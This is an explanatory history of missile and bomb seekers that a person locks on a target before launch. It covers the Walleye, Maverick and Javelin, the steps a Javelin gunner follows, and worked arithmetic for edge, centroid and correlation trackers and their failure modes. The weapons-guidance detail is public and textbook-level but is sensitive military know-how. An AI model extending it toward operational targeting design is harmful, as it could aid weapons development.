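# Missile seekers that a human locks on a target before launch, from Walleye and Maverick to Javelin

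## What it means to lock a seeker before firing

A seeker is the sensor and electronics in the nose of a guided weapon that find the direction to a target and send it to the steering. In some weapons the sensor is a camera, and a person watches its picture on a screen before firing. The person marks an object in the picture, and the seeker starts to track it. The weapon leaves the aircraft or launch tube only after this tracking has started, and it steers itself the rest of the way.

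American forces have used such weapons since the Vietnam War. The Walleye, an unpowered glide bomb with a television camera in its nose, entered use in 1967, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Martin Marietta AGM-62 Walleye I*. The Maverick is a rocket-powered missile that aircraft fire at tanks, ships and air defences. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-65 Maverick* dates the first television model to August 1972 and the first infrared model to October 1983. The Javelin is a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile with an infrared seeker. It has been in full-rate production since 1994, according to *Javelin*, a product page from Lockheed Martin, one of the missile's two makers.

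### One engagement, step by step

The Javelin is a good first case because the U.S. Army has published a full account of what its gunner does. The weapon consists of a reusable sight with the controls and a disposable tube that holds the missile. The Army's training circular *Javelin* (2013) divides finding a target into four steps, and the gunner makes the judgments in each one.

The first step is detection, in which the gunner searches an assigned area by eye, with binoculars or through the sight for dust, exhaust, movement or warm spots. The gunner then decides whether the object has wheels or tracks, which the Army calls classification. In recognition, the gunner uses clues such as the engine's position and the gun's size to tell, say, a tank from a tracked personnel carrier. The last step, identification, establishes the vehicle's particular type and whose it is. The Army acknowledges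 that a gunner may know enough to fire before identification, but still asks for it because an enemy and an ally may own the same model of vehicle.

Through all this the equipment only supplies a picture. It puts no name to anything in view.

A human also selects the target, deciding that this object is to be attacked, but the gunner need not make that decision alone. A gunner may fire only inside an assigned sector. The commander sets the order in which gunners attack different kinds of vehicle, and a leader may pick out the target by radio. In the Army's example, the leader identifies a BMP, a Soviet-designed infantry vehicle, 200 metres to the right of a known landmark. Two or three people can therefore be involved in choosing the target, though only the gunner is looking through the sight.

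The gunner then has to point the seeker. The eyepiece switches from the sight's picture to the missile camera's, and the gunner must find the same vehicle again in a much narrower field of view. The seeker sees an area one degree wide, or about 35 metres across at a distance of 2,000 metres.

To lock the seeker, the gunner fits a box, called the track gate, around the vehicle and gives the command to lock. The electronics then try to track what is in the box. They can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the target is a proper one. For example, the seeker may be unable to separate the vehicle from the ground behind it if both are at the same temperature. A gunner who has a poor lock can release it and try again.

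The gunner decides when to launch, although a safety circuit holds back the motors until the other conditions for firing are met. After launch, the gunner has no part in the guidance. The seeker tracks the vehicle, the electronics move the fins, and on impact switches in the nose set off the warhead. The flight takes about 14 seconds at 2,000 metres. A vehicle driving at 36 kilometres an hour would cover 140 metres in that time, so the missile cannot just fly to where the target was when the gunner fired. After impact, someone checks what the missile hit.

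A Maverick pilot follows the same sequence, but faster. According to the U.S. Air Force, the pilot selects the target on a screen, centres the cross hairs on it, locks on and launches, and can then immediately turn away or attack another target.

### How a movable camera gives a direction

Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, an overview of homing missiles from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, sorts seekers into passive, semi-active and active types according to where the energy they sense comes from. A passive seeker senses what the target gives off or reflects by itself. A semi-active seeker needs somebody to light up the target with a radar or laser beam, and an active seeker carries its own transmitter. The camera seekers on Walleye, Maverick and Javelin are passive, so they send out nothing that could warn the target. Passive seekers measure the direction to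 an object but do not readily give its distance or closing speed.

The direction comes from simple geometry. Each picture element of a camera covers a small fixed angle, equal to the width of one detector divided by the focal length of the lens. Koretsky, Nicoll and Taylor (2013), in *A Tutorial on Electro-Optical/Infrared (EO/IR) Theory and Systems*, work through an ordinary digital camera with detectors 10 micrometres wide behind a 100-millimetre lens. The angle is

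10 × 10⁻⁶ m ÷ 100 × 10⁻³ m = 10⁻⁴ radians,

which spans 10 centimetres at a distance of one kilometre. An object one metre square at that range fills about 100 picture elements. If it sits ten elements to the right of centre, it lies a thousandth of a radian to the right of where the camera is pointing. Add that to the angle of the camera itself and the result is the direction to the object.

The camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised pivoting mount that lets it turn independently of the missile's body. As Koretsky and colleagues describe the cycle, a processor estimates where the target is in the latest picture, usually by searching only a small part of it. The processor then turns the gimbal until the target is back in the centre, the camera delivers a new picture, and the cycle starts again. *Automatic Tracking Systems*, a chapter from a naval weapons textbook, distinguishes the line of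 sight, which runs from the sensor to the target, from the tracking line, along which the sensor actually points. An ideal tracker would keep the two identical, but when the target moves, the tracking line usually lags slightly behind the line of sight. The loop keeps this gap small but never quite closes it. The target also shifts in the picture when the missile rolls or pitches, even if the target has not moved, and gyroscopes help the tracker distinguish this shift from the target's own movement.

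A missile can hit a moving target by tracking only its direction. Sailors know that a ship is on course to collide with them if it stays on the same bearing and looks larger and larger. Proportional navigation, which Palumbo calls one of the oldest and most widely used steering rules, applies this principle by turning the missile in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target is swinging. Once the line stops swinging, the missile is on a collision course.

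This loop does not depend on what the object is, so it would track a haystack with crisp outlines as well as a tank. The processor only has to find the same thing again in the next picture, by its edges, by the middle of a bright or dark patch, or by comparison with a stored piece of image.

### Television and infrared pictures

A television seeker forms its picture from visible light, nearly all of it reflected sunlight. An imaging infrared seeker uses the heat radiation that every object gives off. Objects near room temperature radiate most strongly at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 12 micrometres, more than ten times those of visible light.

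The infrared picture therefore works at night, which was the main reason for fitting it to the Maverick. According to Air Combat Command's *AGM-65 Maverick* (2022), the infrared model gives the pilot a picture in darkness and in hazy or bad weather; the television model was for daylight. But Koretsky and colleagues warn that dust, smoke, cloud, fog and even high humidity degrade both kinds of sensor.

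The two pictures also show different things. In the Javelin's eyepiece, warm surfaces appear light green and cold ones dark green or black. If a tank has been driving, its running gear and engine show up, and the engine may keep glowing for several hours after the tank stops. A tank that has stood cold for a long time can appear as a dark shape or blend into its surroundings. Paint and markings, which people rely on in daylight, may barely show, and ordinary window glass completely blocks the longer infrared wavelengths. Koretsky and colleagues note that long-wave images look unnatural in some ways to people used to visible light. The U.S. Army therefore trains its gunners on thermal images of vehicles as well as daylight photographs.

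What both kinds of seeker need is contrast. A common measure is

C = (T − B) ÷ (T + B),

where T is the sensor's reading from the target and B its reading from the background. A target 10 per cent brighter than its surroundings scores about 0.05, and one that matches them scores zero and disappears. For television this happens when a grey vehicle stands on grey ground. The infrared equivalent is a vehicle at the temperature of the ground, which the Army calls crossover. A vehicle can vanish from one kind of picture while it is plain in the other.

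### Three terms that people run together

Lock-on before launch means that the seeker is already tracking the chosen target when the weapon is fired. With lock-on after launch, the seeker finds and starts tracking a target only in flight. Fire-and-forget is a separate property, meaning that the weapon needs nothing from the operator after launch. Javelin is both locked before launch and fire-and-forget, which may be why people often confuse the two, but other weapons can have one property without the other.

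Some missiles still need guidance from outside after launch, even if their seekers were locked before firing. The clearest case is the laser-guided Hellfire, which attack helicopters fire at tanks. Its seeker homes on laser light reflected from the target, so somebody has to keep a beam on the target while the missile flies. According to *TM 1-1520-238-10*, the operator's manual for the Apache helicopter, crews can lock the same missile before or after firing, depending only on when the laser comes on. The beam can also come from somewhere other than the helicopter that fired. Lockheed Martin advertises the later Hellfire II for use with a remote designator, such as another aircraft or a soldier on the ground.

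A Javelin gunner indicates the target once, before launch. In a semi-active system, the person holding the laser keeps indicating the target throughout the flight, and Palumbo writes that the source of the beam is "largely responsible for target selection".

Lock-on after launch can also be fire-and-forget. Palumbo describes missiles that receive a prediction of the target's location before launch, fly towards that point using their internal instruments, and then use the seeker to search for the target and home on it. If the seeker is passive or carries its own transmitter, the launcher may have nothing left to do after firing. But the operator has chosen where the seeker will search, perhaps after studying a particular target there, and the seeker selects which object to follow.

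A weapon can even be fire-and-forget without a lock. The gunner of an NLAW, a short-range anti-tank missile, follows a moving vehicle through the sight for a few seconds. The missile's electronics calculate how fast the vehicle is crossing, and the missile then flies to the vehicle's predicted position. It has no seeker, so it can't follow the vehicle if the driver brakes.

### What the person chose and what the machine follows

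These terms don't specify whether a person or software picked the target. Koretsky and colleagues note that a human at a display may locate the target for an image tracker, or automatic target recognition software may do so by assigning objects in sensor data to classes such as tank or truck. The tracker then locks on and follows the target the same way in both cases. A fire-and-forget weapon could therefore be locked before launch on a target that software picked. Users of Walleye, Maverick and Javelin describe a person picking the target.

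Any judgement about human control over these weapons must therefore consider what the person chose and what the machine retains afterwards. A gunner may have chosen a vehicle known to be hostile, or a warm shape of about the right size in a place where a leader said the enemy would be. The lock can be identical in both cases. According to the National Museum of the USAF, the Walleye compares the current image with the image at the moment of lock and corrects its course. The pilot gives the bomb part of an image, but not the reasons for choosing it.

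The pilot's choice of target and the seeker's tracking can fail independently. A pilot can lock a friendly vehicle, believing it is hostile, and the seeker will follow it. Or the pilot can choose correctly, but the tracker can slip in flight from the tank to a burning truck beside it. Better identification before launch would help with the first error but not the second.

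## Walleye and the origin of the contrast lock

The idea of a television bomb is older than that of a lock. In 1934 Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer at the Radio Corporation of America, proposed a "flying torpedo with an electric eye". By 1943 the U.S. Army and Navy were both considering television guidance for bombs. Germany developed a television version of its Hs 293 glide bomb but never used that version operationally. In all these weapons a human steered using the camera's picture. Lawson's *History of the Navy at China Lake, California, Volume 4*, the Navy's authorised history of its desert weapons laboratory, describes an American design called Robin, a glider with a camera in the nose and a television transmitter and radio controls in the tail. The operator watched the screen and guided it all the way to the target.

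Steering the bomb by radio had two drawbacks. The aircraft had to stay in the area while the bomb flew, which was becoming more dangerous as anti-aircraft guns gained radar. An enemy could also jam the picture sent back from the bomb or the commands sent to it. If the bomb could keep itself on the target after release, the aircraft could leave and there would be no radio link to jam.

### Who invented the lock

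In 1951 Frederick Alpers and a team at a Navy laboratory in Corona, California, developed AVOSET, a system that found edges in a television picture and followed them automatically. An edge is a line where light meets dark, such as the side of a pale building against trees. AVOSET was an early contrast tracker, a device that follows a patch brighter or darker than its surroundings. Alpers later said, "We couldn't really sell it," and nobody built a missile around it.

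Six years later, two engineers at China Lake, Jack Crawford and William Woodworth, asked their department head to support a similar system for a bomb. Crawford had seen Korean War photographs of a bridge still standing in countryside full of craters, and thought of the pilots who had kept going back to it. William McLean, the laboratory's technical director and inventor of the Sidewinder air-to-air missile, did not expect the television bomb to work, but he let them try.

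Lawson calls Crawford and Woodworth the co-inventors and says they were seeking support in 1957. A popular version of the story, which Woodworth himself told, gives the central part to Norman Kay, a China Lake engineer who built televisions as a hobby. In 1958 Kay made a camera with a small circuit that put a blip in the picture, and the blip could follow moving objects. Kay's circuit may well have helped the project, but it was not the first automatic tracker, since AVOSET came seven years earlier.

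The engineers began with discretionary money and informal help from other programmes, including Sidewinder. They eventually got $95,000 from an office developing a family of bombs with names ending in "eye". Their project, first called Snoopy and then Fetch, became Walleye.

According to Lawson, Crawford's breakthrough was to divide the tracking between two loops. In one, the electronics moved a small gate within the picture to keep it on an edge. In the other, motors turned the camera to follow the gate. The difference between where the camera pointed and where the gate lay also gave the signals for moving the fins. The tracker could only find an edge and try to stay on it. It was "not smart enough to know that a bridge is a bridge", according to Marc Moulton, who helped design a later Walleye seeker.

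The first self-guided bomb, dropped in 1962, fell out of control because someone had connected a control loop backwards. Sources differ on the date of the first success. Lawson writes that the second bomb guided itself to a target on 27 November 1962, but HistoryCentral's chronology *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995* gives a direct hit on 29 January 1963 as the first demonstration of automatic homing. The earlier drop may have been a development test and the later one the formal demonstration, but neither account explains the difference.

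### What the pilot did and what the bomb did

The cockpit screen showed the view from the bomb's nose, with two vertical and two horizontal lines enclosing a small square in the middle. The square marked the area the tracker would use. The pilot dived towards the target, brought the square onto it and commanded the lock. After checking on the screen that the bomb was tracking, the pilot released it and turned away.

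From then on the bomb guided itself, gliding about 3.5 metres forward for every metre it fell. Its tracker followed the edge it was locked onto, but could lose it. A small propeller in the airstream drove a generator that powered the electronics and moved the fins.

President Lyndon Johnson explained this division of work to reporters in early 1964, when Walleye was still in development. The pilot focused the camera on the target, he said, and then "the mechanism in the bomb takes over". The tracker worked on the camera's electrical signal, so the bomb did not need the internal television screen that Johnson said the mechanism watched.

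### From the production contract to Hanoi

The Navy gave Martin Marietta the production contract in January 1966, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *AGM-62 Walleye II*. Lawson puts the contract's value at $24 million. On 12 January 1967, the Navy declared the bomb ready for use, although it had not quite finished the operational evaluation. Attack Squadron 212 took Walleye to Vietnam aboard the carrier Bon Homme Richard and completed the evaluation in combat.

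The China Laker's *WALLEYE Combat Introduction* (2013), an excerpt from a development history by G. R. Wallace, describes the squadron's cautious start. For its first strikes, on 11 March 1967, the squadron chose lightly defended targets in North Vietnam, which kept the risk low while pilots gained experience and let them film the results. A second aircraft with cameras followed each bomb down. The pilots knew that this was dangerous because, in a 1965 test, debris from the target had torn a wing off a photographer's aircraft, which crashed and killed the pilot.

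Pilots received most of their targets in a briefing before take-off. The planners considered the defences, terrain and weather, as well as anything else in the picture that might draw the tracker off the target. According to The China Laker, President Johnson personally approved using Walleye on the Hanoi power plant because the weapon met his conditions for limiting damage around the site. The squadron hit the plant on 19 May 1967. The pilot who placed the square on the plant chose the aimpoint, but others had already selected the target.

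Every Walleye that the squadron used against a building was a direct hit, partly because windows made good aimpoints. A dark opening in a lighter wall has sharp edges on all sides. Results against bridges were mixed. Walleyes hit nine wooden bridges and put all of them out of use, but they did only moderate damage to three medium-sized steel ones, and the result against one large steel bridge was disappointing. Direct hits in 1967 also failed to bring down a single span of the Thanh Hoa bridge, south of Hanoi, because the warhead was too small to break a pier even if the lock put the bomb on one.

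### Why results were worse elsewhere

*Holding the Course* (Lawson, 2022), the next volume of the Navy history, gives success rates for the whole war. The table lists them alongside earlier figures from Lawson's fourth volume, but the figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Launches | Number | Result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in 1966 | 50 | 31 (62%) | No measurable miss |
| Attack Squadron 212 in 1967 | More than 43 | 39 (about 90%) | Hit on target |
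| Air Force combat evaluation | 9 | 8 (89%) | Direct hit |
| All Walleye I to the end of 1973 | 629 | 71% | Success in combat |
| Walleye II in 1972 | 85 | 81% | Within 15 feet (4.6 metres), warhead exploded, target damaged |

Some of the drop from about 90 to 71 per cent may come from this change in what counted as a success. Only one of the two standards would count a bomb that flew perfectly but failed to explode as a hit. The figures therefore cannot show how often the tracker lost its target.

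Still, other sources agree that Walleye did worse in harder conditions. FAS reports that the Air Force began combat tests in August 1967 and got excellent results in good visibility against distinct, lightly defended targets, but that later missions in more demanding conditions were less successful. According to Air Force Magazine (2010), weather and the kinds of targets in Vietnam often kept the bomb from working, because it needed sharp contrast to lock. Each bomb also cost $35,000. Walleye made up only about 6 per cent of the precision-guided weapons used in the war, partly because laser-guided bombs had appeared.

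Heavy defences probably make the bomb less accurate because they push pilots to launch from farther away. At twice the distance, an object covers only a quarter as much of the picture, so the camera has less of an edge to lock on to, and any haze blurs that edge more. The pilot may also have less time to check the lock. The China Laker attributes the Navy's better record to its interest in proving the bomb's accuracy, which led planners to choose shorter launch ranges. Squadron 212's record therefore comes from favourable conditions that it had partly chosen, and is a poor guide to how the bomb would do in general.

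China Lake later reduced the effect of haze with a camera tube that used deep red light. Haze and smoke scatter mostly blue light, so the red picture was clearer.

### The data link

The damage to bridges had shown that the Navy needed a bigger warhead, and in 1969 China Lake began work on Walleye II. One version later got larger wings, which let a pilot release it from beyond the range of the anti-aircraft missiles of the time. At that distance, however, the pilot might not be able to see the target.

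Max Smith, the programme manager, explained that at 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) the camera could show a town or a bend in a river but not a door or window. The example in the previous section was an ordinary modern camera, not Walleye's, with pixels that each cover 10⁻⁴ radians. At 56 kilometres, each of those pixels would span 5.6 metres, which is wider than a door.

The engineers solved this with a two-way radio link that carried the bomb's picture to an aircraft and the aircraft's commands to the bomb. A pilot could lock the bomb onto a lake or town near the target and let it fly for 10 to 20 nautical miles. When the target became clear on the screen, the pilot moved the aimpoint onto it with a joystick. The controller could also switch to a different target, and did not have to be in the aircraft that had released the bomb.

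A 1972 test shows how much this changed what a lock meant. The plan was to lock onto a group of ten trailers, release the bomb, and move the aimpoint to a truck farther down the road. Before release, however, the seeker locked onto terrain to the left of the trailers. Ground control told the pilot to launch anyway. Thirty-eight seconds into the flight, after turning away, the pilot took over and moved the lock to the trailers. The pilot later searched for the truck, but cloud blocked the view and ground control ordered a return to the trailers. The bomb hit the centre of one after 132 seconds, with the aircraft about 46 kilometres away.

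Lawson counts the test as a success, and the link did work. The operator used it to correct a lock that would otherwise have sent the bomb into the ground. But the bomb never reached the truck, its intended final target. The link could help only if the operator found the target in time. The same problem occurred in combat in July 1972, when the Navy tried three of the new bombs. One hit a bridge, and an operator steered another into a cave that held a coastal gun. The third hit the ground before its controller had recognised the target area.

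The data-link version entered regular service in 1974. The enemy could try to jam its radio link, a risk the first Walleye had been designed to avoid, and the Navy later built a more resistant link. The data link also separated locking from target selection. The pilot had to make the final choice of target before releasing the original Walleye, but with the link could lock onto a lake and choose the real target a minute or more later.

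### The target and its shadow

Navy pilots still used Walleye in the 1991 Gulf War, by then from the F/A-18 fighter. The U.S. General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, interviewed pilots for its 1997 evaluation of the air campaign. F/A-18 pilots said they sometimes could not tell a target from its own shadow, which made it hard to be sure they had marked the target itself. They also complained that dawn and dusk often provided too little light for the contrast the bomb needed, although the haze version could work in some of these conditions.

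The confusion can arise when a vehicle and its shadow are almost equally dark. Suppose that pale sand has a brightness of 100 in the camera's signal, a dark vehicle 30 and its shadow 28. By the contrast measure in the previous section, the vehicle scores −0.54 against the sand and the shadow −0.56, where the minus sign means darker, so both stand out clearly. But the vehicle scores only 0.03 against its shadow, so the two can look like a single dark patch. The strong edges are around the outside of that patch, and some of them belong to the shadow.

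A contrast tracker can hold the edge of a shadow as firmly as the edge of a vehicle, so the pilot could not tell from a steady lock on the screen that the tracker had the wrong one.

How much this matters depends partly on how high the sun is. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a vehicle three metres high casts a three-metre shadow, and the middle of that shadow is 1.5 metres from the vehicle's base. At 10 degrees, the shadow is 17 metres long and its middle is 8.5 metres away. A bomb that landed there would have missed by more than the 15 feet (4.6 metres) the Navy allowed for a success in Vietnam.

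Shadows also helped pilots. The General Accounting Office notes that in the flat, single-coloured desert a shadow could make a camouflaged object stand out. A pilot could then find a hidden vehicle by its shadow but still have trouble locking on to the vehicle itself. A data link let the operator look again as the bomb came closer and the picture grew larger, but only through the same camera. If the vehicle and its shadow were equally dark, a larger picture might not separate them.

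## How a tracker follows a patch of image

The Walleye's tracker measured only brightness, so it could follow a shadow as steadily as the vehicle beside it. The same is true of the other classical trackers, whose rules engineers wrote by hand instead of training software on example images. Each starts from the target's position in the last image and searches for the target in the next, often 30 to 60 times a second.

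Engineers have mostly used three methods. An edge tracker, like Walleye's, follows edges in the picture. A centroid tracker steers at the average position of the pixels it counts as target. A correlation tracker stores a small piece of the picture and searches each new picture for the best match. Decades after the first television bombs, *Auto-video Tracking System* (Chauhan, Singh and colleagues, 2008), a paper from an Indian defence laboratory, still listed these three as the available choices.

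### Finding an edge

An edge is any place where brightness changes rapidly in one direction, in the loose definition of Nayar (2022), in *Edge Detection*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University. A television camera delivers its picture as a stack of horizontal scan lines, so a tracker can look for such changes as each line arrives. Suppose that one line crosses a pale hut in front of dark trees, and that ten neighbouring readings are

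40, 42, 41, 43, 120, 122, 121, 119, 44, 42.

Subtracting each reading from the one after it gives

+2, −1, +2, +77, +2, −1, −2, −75, −2.

If the tracker counts any change larger than 30 as an edge, it finds two edges, one on each side of the hut. The hut covers the fifth through eighth readings, so its middle is at 6.5. If both edges appear one place later in the next picture, the hut has moved one pixel to the right, and the motors turn the camera to follow.

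*Novel Concepts in Real-Time Optical Tracking* (Gilbert and Giles, 1978) describes edge tracking as a threshold on the change in brightness. It calls a tracker that uses a threshold on brightness itself a contrast tracker. Both methods work only if the target differs from its surroundings, so in a wider sense Walleye, which followed edges, was a contrast tracker too.

Real edges are seldom as clean as the hut's. A machine-vision textbook chapter, also called *Edge Detection*, distinguishes a step, where brightness jumps at once, from a ramp, where it rises over several pixels. Haze or poor focus can turn a step into a ramp. The brightness across the hut's left side might then be 43, 62, 81, 100, 120. The total rise is still 77, but no single change exceeds 20, so a tracker with a threshold of 30 finds no edge there, even though a person looking at the screen would still see the hut.

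An edge fixes position in only one direction. A tracker can use the top of a long wall to judge how high to point, but the picture looks the same if the camera slides along the wall. The tracker therefore needs a second edge running the other way, such as the corner of a building or the side of a window.

Edge trackers need a cleaner image than centroid or correlation trackers. According to Chauhan and colleagues, they need a signal more than four times the noise, while the other two methods need twice the noise. One reason is that an edge tracker uses differences between neighbouring readings. If each reading has its own random error, the difference between two of them has an error about 1.4 times as large.

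### Averaging the bright pixels

A centroid tracker first sorts pixels into target and background. The simplest way is to choose a brightness threshold, then set every pixel above it to 1 and every other pixel to 0. The result is a binary image, which Nayar (2022), in *Binary Images*, calls the simplest type used in computer vision. For a target darker than its surroundings, the tracker instead treats the pixels below a threshold as target.

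A fixed threshold fails when the light changes. Chauhan and colleagues therefore describe one that moves with the picture:

threshold = average + N × (peak − average),

where the average and peak are brightness levels inside the track gate and N is a number between 0.1 and 0.9. With an average of 100, a peak of 150 and N at 0.5, the threshold is 125. If a cloud takes 30 units off everything, the threshold drops to 95 and the same pixels still pass.

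The tracker then computes the average position of the pixels that passed. For the horizontal direction the formula is

x̄ = Σwx ÷ Σw,

where x is a pixel's column, w is its weight and Σ means adding up over all the pixels in the gate. The weight can be 1 for every pixel above the threshold, or it can be the pixel's brightness, so that hotter parts pull harder. The tracker does the same for the rows.

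If six equally hot pixels lie in columns 9, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11, the tracker averages the column numbers and aims at column 10, the middle of the hot patch. Averaging also smooths out noise, because a flickering pixel at one side of a large patch hardly moves the aimpoint. The typical tracker that Chauhan and colleagues specify gives the target's position with a random error of less than half a pixel.

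Dividing by Σw matters because the target's image grows as the missile approaches. When the distance falls from 2,000 metres to 500, the target covers 16 times as many pixels. Without the division, the steering signal for a target slightly off centre would grow with the image. *Adaptive video centroid tracker* (Prince, 1976), a patent assigned to Hughes Aircraft, describes a tracker that compensates by weakening the signal as the total area of the target image rises.

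The average becomes a problem when something else is hot. Suppose that a second patch enters the gate, with six more equally hot pixels in columns 15, 15, 16, 16, 17 and 17. These add up to 96, and the calculation becomes

x̄ = (60 + 96) ÷ 12 = 13.

The aimpoint is in column 13, in the gap between the nearest hot pixels, which are in columns 11 and 15. If the tracker weights pixels by brightness and the second patch is twice as bright as the first, the aimpoint moves further toward it, to column 14. The formula doesn't account for which patch was there first. When the two separate again and one leaves the gate, the tracker will follow whichever remains.

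In November 1979 the U.S. Army Missile Command held a workshop on imaging trackers at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. GACIAC, a defence information centre, published the papers as *Proceedings of the Open Sessions of the Workshop on Imaging Trackers*. In one of them, Captain Benjamin Reischer of the Army's night-vision laboratory wrote that a second object entering the window pulls the aimpoint to a spot between the two objects, so the tracker often loses the original target.

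Two objects can merge into one in the image without touching. *Advanced Target Tracking Concepts*, a Honeywell progress report by Narendra and Westover, shows two infrared pictures of tanks taken 240 milliseconds apart. In the earlier picture, the software finds two hot spots. In the later one, a tank has moved partly in front of another, and the software finds only one hot spot.

Even a lone target can shift the aimpoint. The centre of the hot pixels may be near a vehicle's engine, at one end, rather than in its middle. As the vehicle turns, different warm surfaces come into view and this centre moves, even if the middle of the vehicle is where the tracker expects it. Reischer calls this "aimpoint wander" and ranks it among the most significant errors in systems that track from a distance.

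### The gate that fits itself

All of this depends on what is inside the track gate. A target six pixels wide and three high, the minimum size in the specification that Chauhan and colleagues give, covers 18 pixels. A gate 20 pixels square holds 400, so 382 of them are background. If one background pixel in a hundred exceeds the threshold, about four stray pixels enter the average. A gate of eight by five pixels holds only 22 background pixels, so most pictures would contain no stray pixels. But the smaller gate leaves a margin of only one pixel on each side, so a target that jumps two pixels between pictures is partly outside it.

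The best gate is therefore slightly larger than the target and changes with it. In the first television trackers, a person had to make those changes. *TV Tracker Fits Gate To Target And Reads V-Angle* (Thomas, Collins and Steele, 1978) traces the trackers back to radar systems of the late 1950s that followed an echo while the radar kept scanning. One of the earliest television trackers came from Norden in 1960, for a military test centre. The operator set the width and height of its rectangular gate separately.

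The operator of the Norden device also had to keep adjusting the level at which the device detected a target. If the target changed from lighter than its background to darker, as an aircraft might when passing from dark hills to bright sky, the operator had to throw a switch. The tracker reportedly worked when the target was large or strong enough, though its circuits tended to drift. A device like this could help a person at a test range, but it would have been little use in a missile whose operator had turned away after launch.

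In 1963 the Southern Research Institute, a contract laboratory, delivered a different kind of tracker to the Army's missile developers. Its gate adjusted to the outline of the contrasting area, which kept out much of the background. After three generations of improvements, the institute's Adaptive Gate Tracker became the baseline concept, or starting design, for Maverick's guidance unit, according to Thomas and colleagues. The tracker in the finished missile may have differed from it in detail.

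*Contour fitting pictorial tracking gate*, a patent, describes a tracker of this type. The tracker adjusts a detector for bright or dark contrast until the selected area stands out from its surroundings. Circuits then draw the gates around that area, matching its shape and size, and the tracker finds the centre. The difference between that centre and the middle of the picture produces a horizontal and a vertical signal, which turn the camera. The gates adjust again in the next picture, so they grow as the target appears larger.

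Sources differ slightly on the dates. Southern Research says in its own history that its engineers Al Thomas and Bob Collins developed a tracking device for Maverick in 1962. Thomas and Collins wrote in 1978 that the device was delivered in 1963 and chosen for Maverick three generations later. Most likely, they began the work in 1962 and the institute's history combines the first device with its later use.

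The Army and the Navy also have competing claims to the first imaging tracker. Lewis Minor, who chaired the 1979 workshop, wrote in the preface to the GACIAC volume that the Army's Missile Command built the first one for missile systems in the early 1960s. By then the Navy's AVOSET had been following edges for a decade, and Walleye was making its first guided drops. Minor could still be right if he meant only missiles, since AVOSET never went into a weapon and Walleye was a bomb.

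Thomas and colleagues wrote in 1978 that, four designs after the self-fitting gate, no single tracker yet had every function that engineers knew to be desirable. A year later Reischer described military trackers in service as typically non-adaptive, with a window that was either fixed or set by the operator, and treated adaptive gates as newly emerging. Reischer was generalising about many kinds of equipment, including trackers on drones and helicopters, so Maverick, in service since 1972 with an adaptive gate in its ancestry, could have been an exception.

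Reischer judged that adaptive gates closed around a high-contrast target fairly well but had difficulty with a faint target among many other objects. This is because the gate fits the outline of the contrasting area. If a vehicle and a bush form one such area, the gate will fit both.

### Matching a stored patch

A correlation tracker does not need the target to stand out as a separate bright or dark area. It cuts a patch out of the picture at lock-on, called the template, and then tries that patch in many positions on the next picture. At each position it computes a score for how well the two agree. One common score is the sum of squared differences,

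D(u, v) = Σ [I(x + u, y + v) − T(x, y)]²,

where T is the template, I is the new picture, and u and v say how far the tracker has shifted the template across and down. The position with the lowest score is the best match.

A single row of pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the template be 2, 8, 5 and the new row be 3, 2, 7, 5, 2. The template fits in three positions:

- At the left end, (3 − 2)² + (2 − 8)² + (7 − 5)² = 41.
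- One pixel to the right, (2 − 2)² + (7 − 8)² + (5 − 5)² = 1.
- Two pixels to the right, (7 − 2)² + (5 − 8)² + (2 − 5)² = 43.

The target has moved one pixel to the right. The score there is far better than the others, although one reading's change from 8 to 7 keeps it from being zero.

If the sun comes out and every reading doubles, the squared difference is large even in the right place. The row 4, 16, 10 has exactly the pattern of 2, 8, 5 but scores 93. Nayar (2025), in *Object Tracking*, therefore recommends normalised correlation where the light may change:

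C(u, v) = Σ I·T ÷ √(Σ I² × Σ T²).

Here a higher score is better, and a perfect match scores 1. The doubled row scores 186 ÷ √(372 × 93) = 1, so the change in light has no effect.

Correlation tracking takes a lot of computing. A template 16 pixels square has 289 possible positions in a picture 32 pixels square, and each position requires 256 comparisons. That is about 74,000 comparisons per picture, or 4.4 million a second at 60 pictures a second. Gilbert and Giles wrote in 1978 that this generally limited correlation trackers to a small search window and a slow update rate. Designers also used cruder scores that took less computing but performed somewhat worse.

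A small search window limits how fast the target can move across the picture. Chauhan and colleagues put the limit at about four pixels in either direction between pictures, at 50 pictures a second. In their example, each pixel covers 20 centimetres at a distance of two kilometres. An aircraft crossing at the speed of sound moves six metres between pictures, or 30 pixels, far beyond the limit. A vehicle driving at 36 kilometres an hour moves 20 centimetres, or one pixel.

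This is one reason why the choice of tracker depends on the scene. Chauhan and colleagues rate the three methods for several combinations of target and background:

| Target and background | Edge | Centroid | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft against sky | Possible | Typical | Possible |
| Aircraft against land | Not typical | Possible | Typical |
| Ship against sea or sky | Typical | Typical | Typical |
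| Ship against shore | Possible | Possible | Typical |
| Vehicle on land | Not typical | Possible | Typical |

The ratings are engineering judgements, not hit rates, but the pattern makes sense. Against empty sky, almost anything above the threshold belongs to the aircraft, so the average is reliable and quick to compute. On land, the rocks, bushes and tracks around a vehicle may be just as bright as the vehicle itself. A correlation tracker can also use the arrangement of light and dark within the patch.

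### Refreshing the patch, and drift

The template goes out of date as the missile flies. A vehicle that is 10 pixels wide at 2,000 metres is 20 pixels wide at 1,000 metres and 40 at 500, so a 10-pixel template of the whole vehicle no longer matches any part of the picture well. The vehicle's appearance may also change as it turns or drives from sun into shade.

David Orton and Gerald Yutzi described an extreme case of this growth at the 1979 workshop, in an infrared seeker that Rockwell International developed for the Army. Its sensor had only 32 by 32 pixels and a field of view of 8 thousandths of a radian, or about half a degree. The tracker had to work from more than 7,000 metres down to 100 metres. At 7,000 metres each pixel covered 1.75 metres, so a target might be only two pixels across. At 100 metres the entire picture was 80 centimetres wide and showed only part of the target's surface,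 so a template from the start of the flight would be useless by then.

The tracker can refresh the template by replacing the old patch with a new one, cut from the latest picture at the place where it found the target, which keeps the size and lighting current. But the tracker never finds the target's position perfectly, and any error goes into the new template. The next search uses this slightly misplaced patch and adds its own small error, and both errors carry over into the next template.

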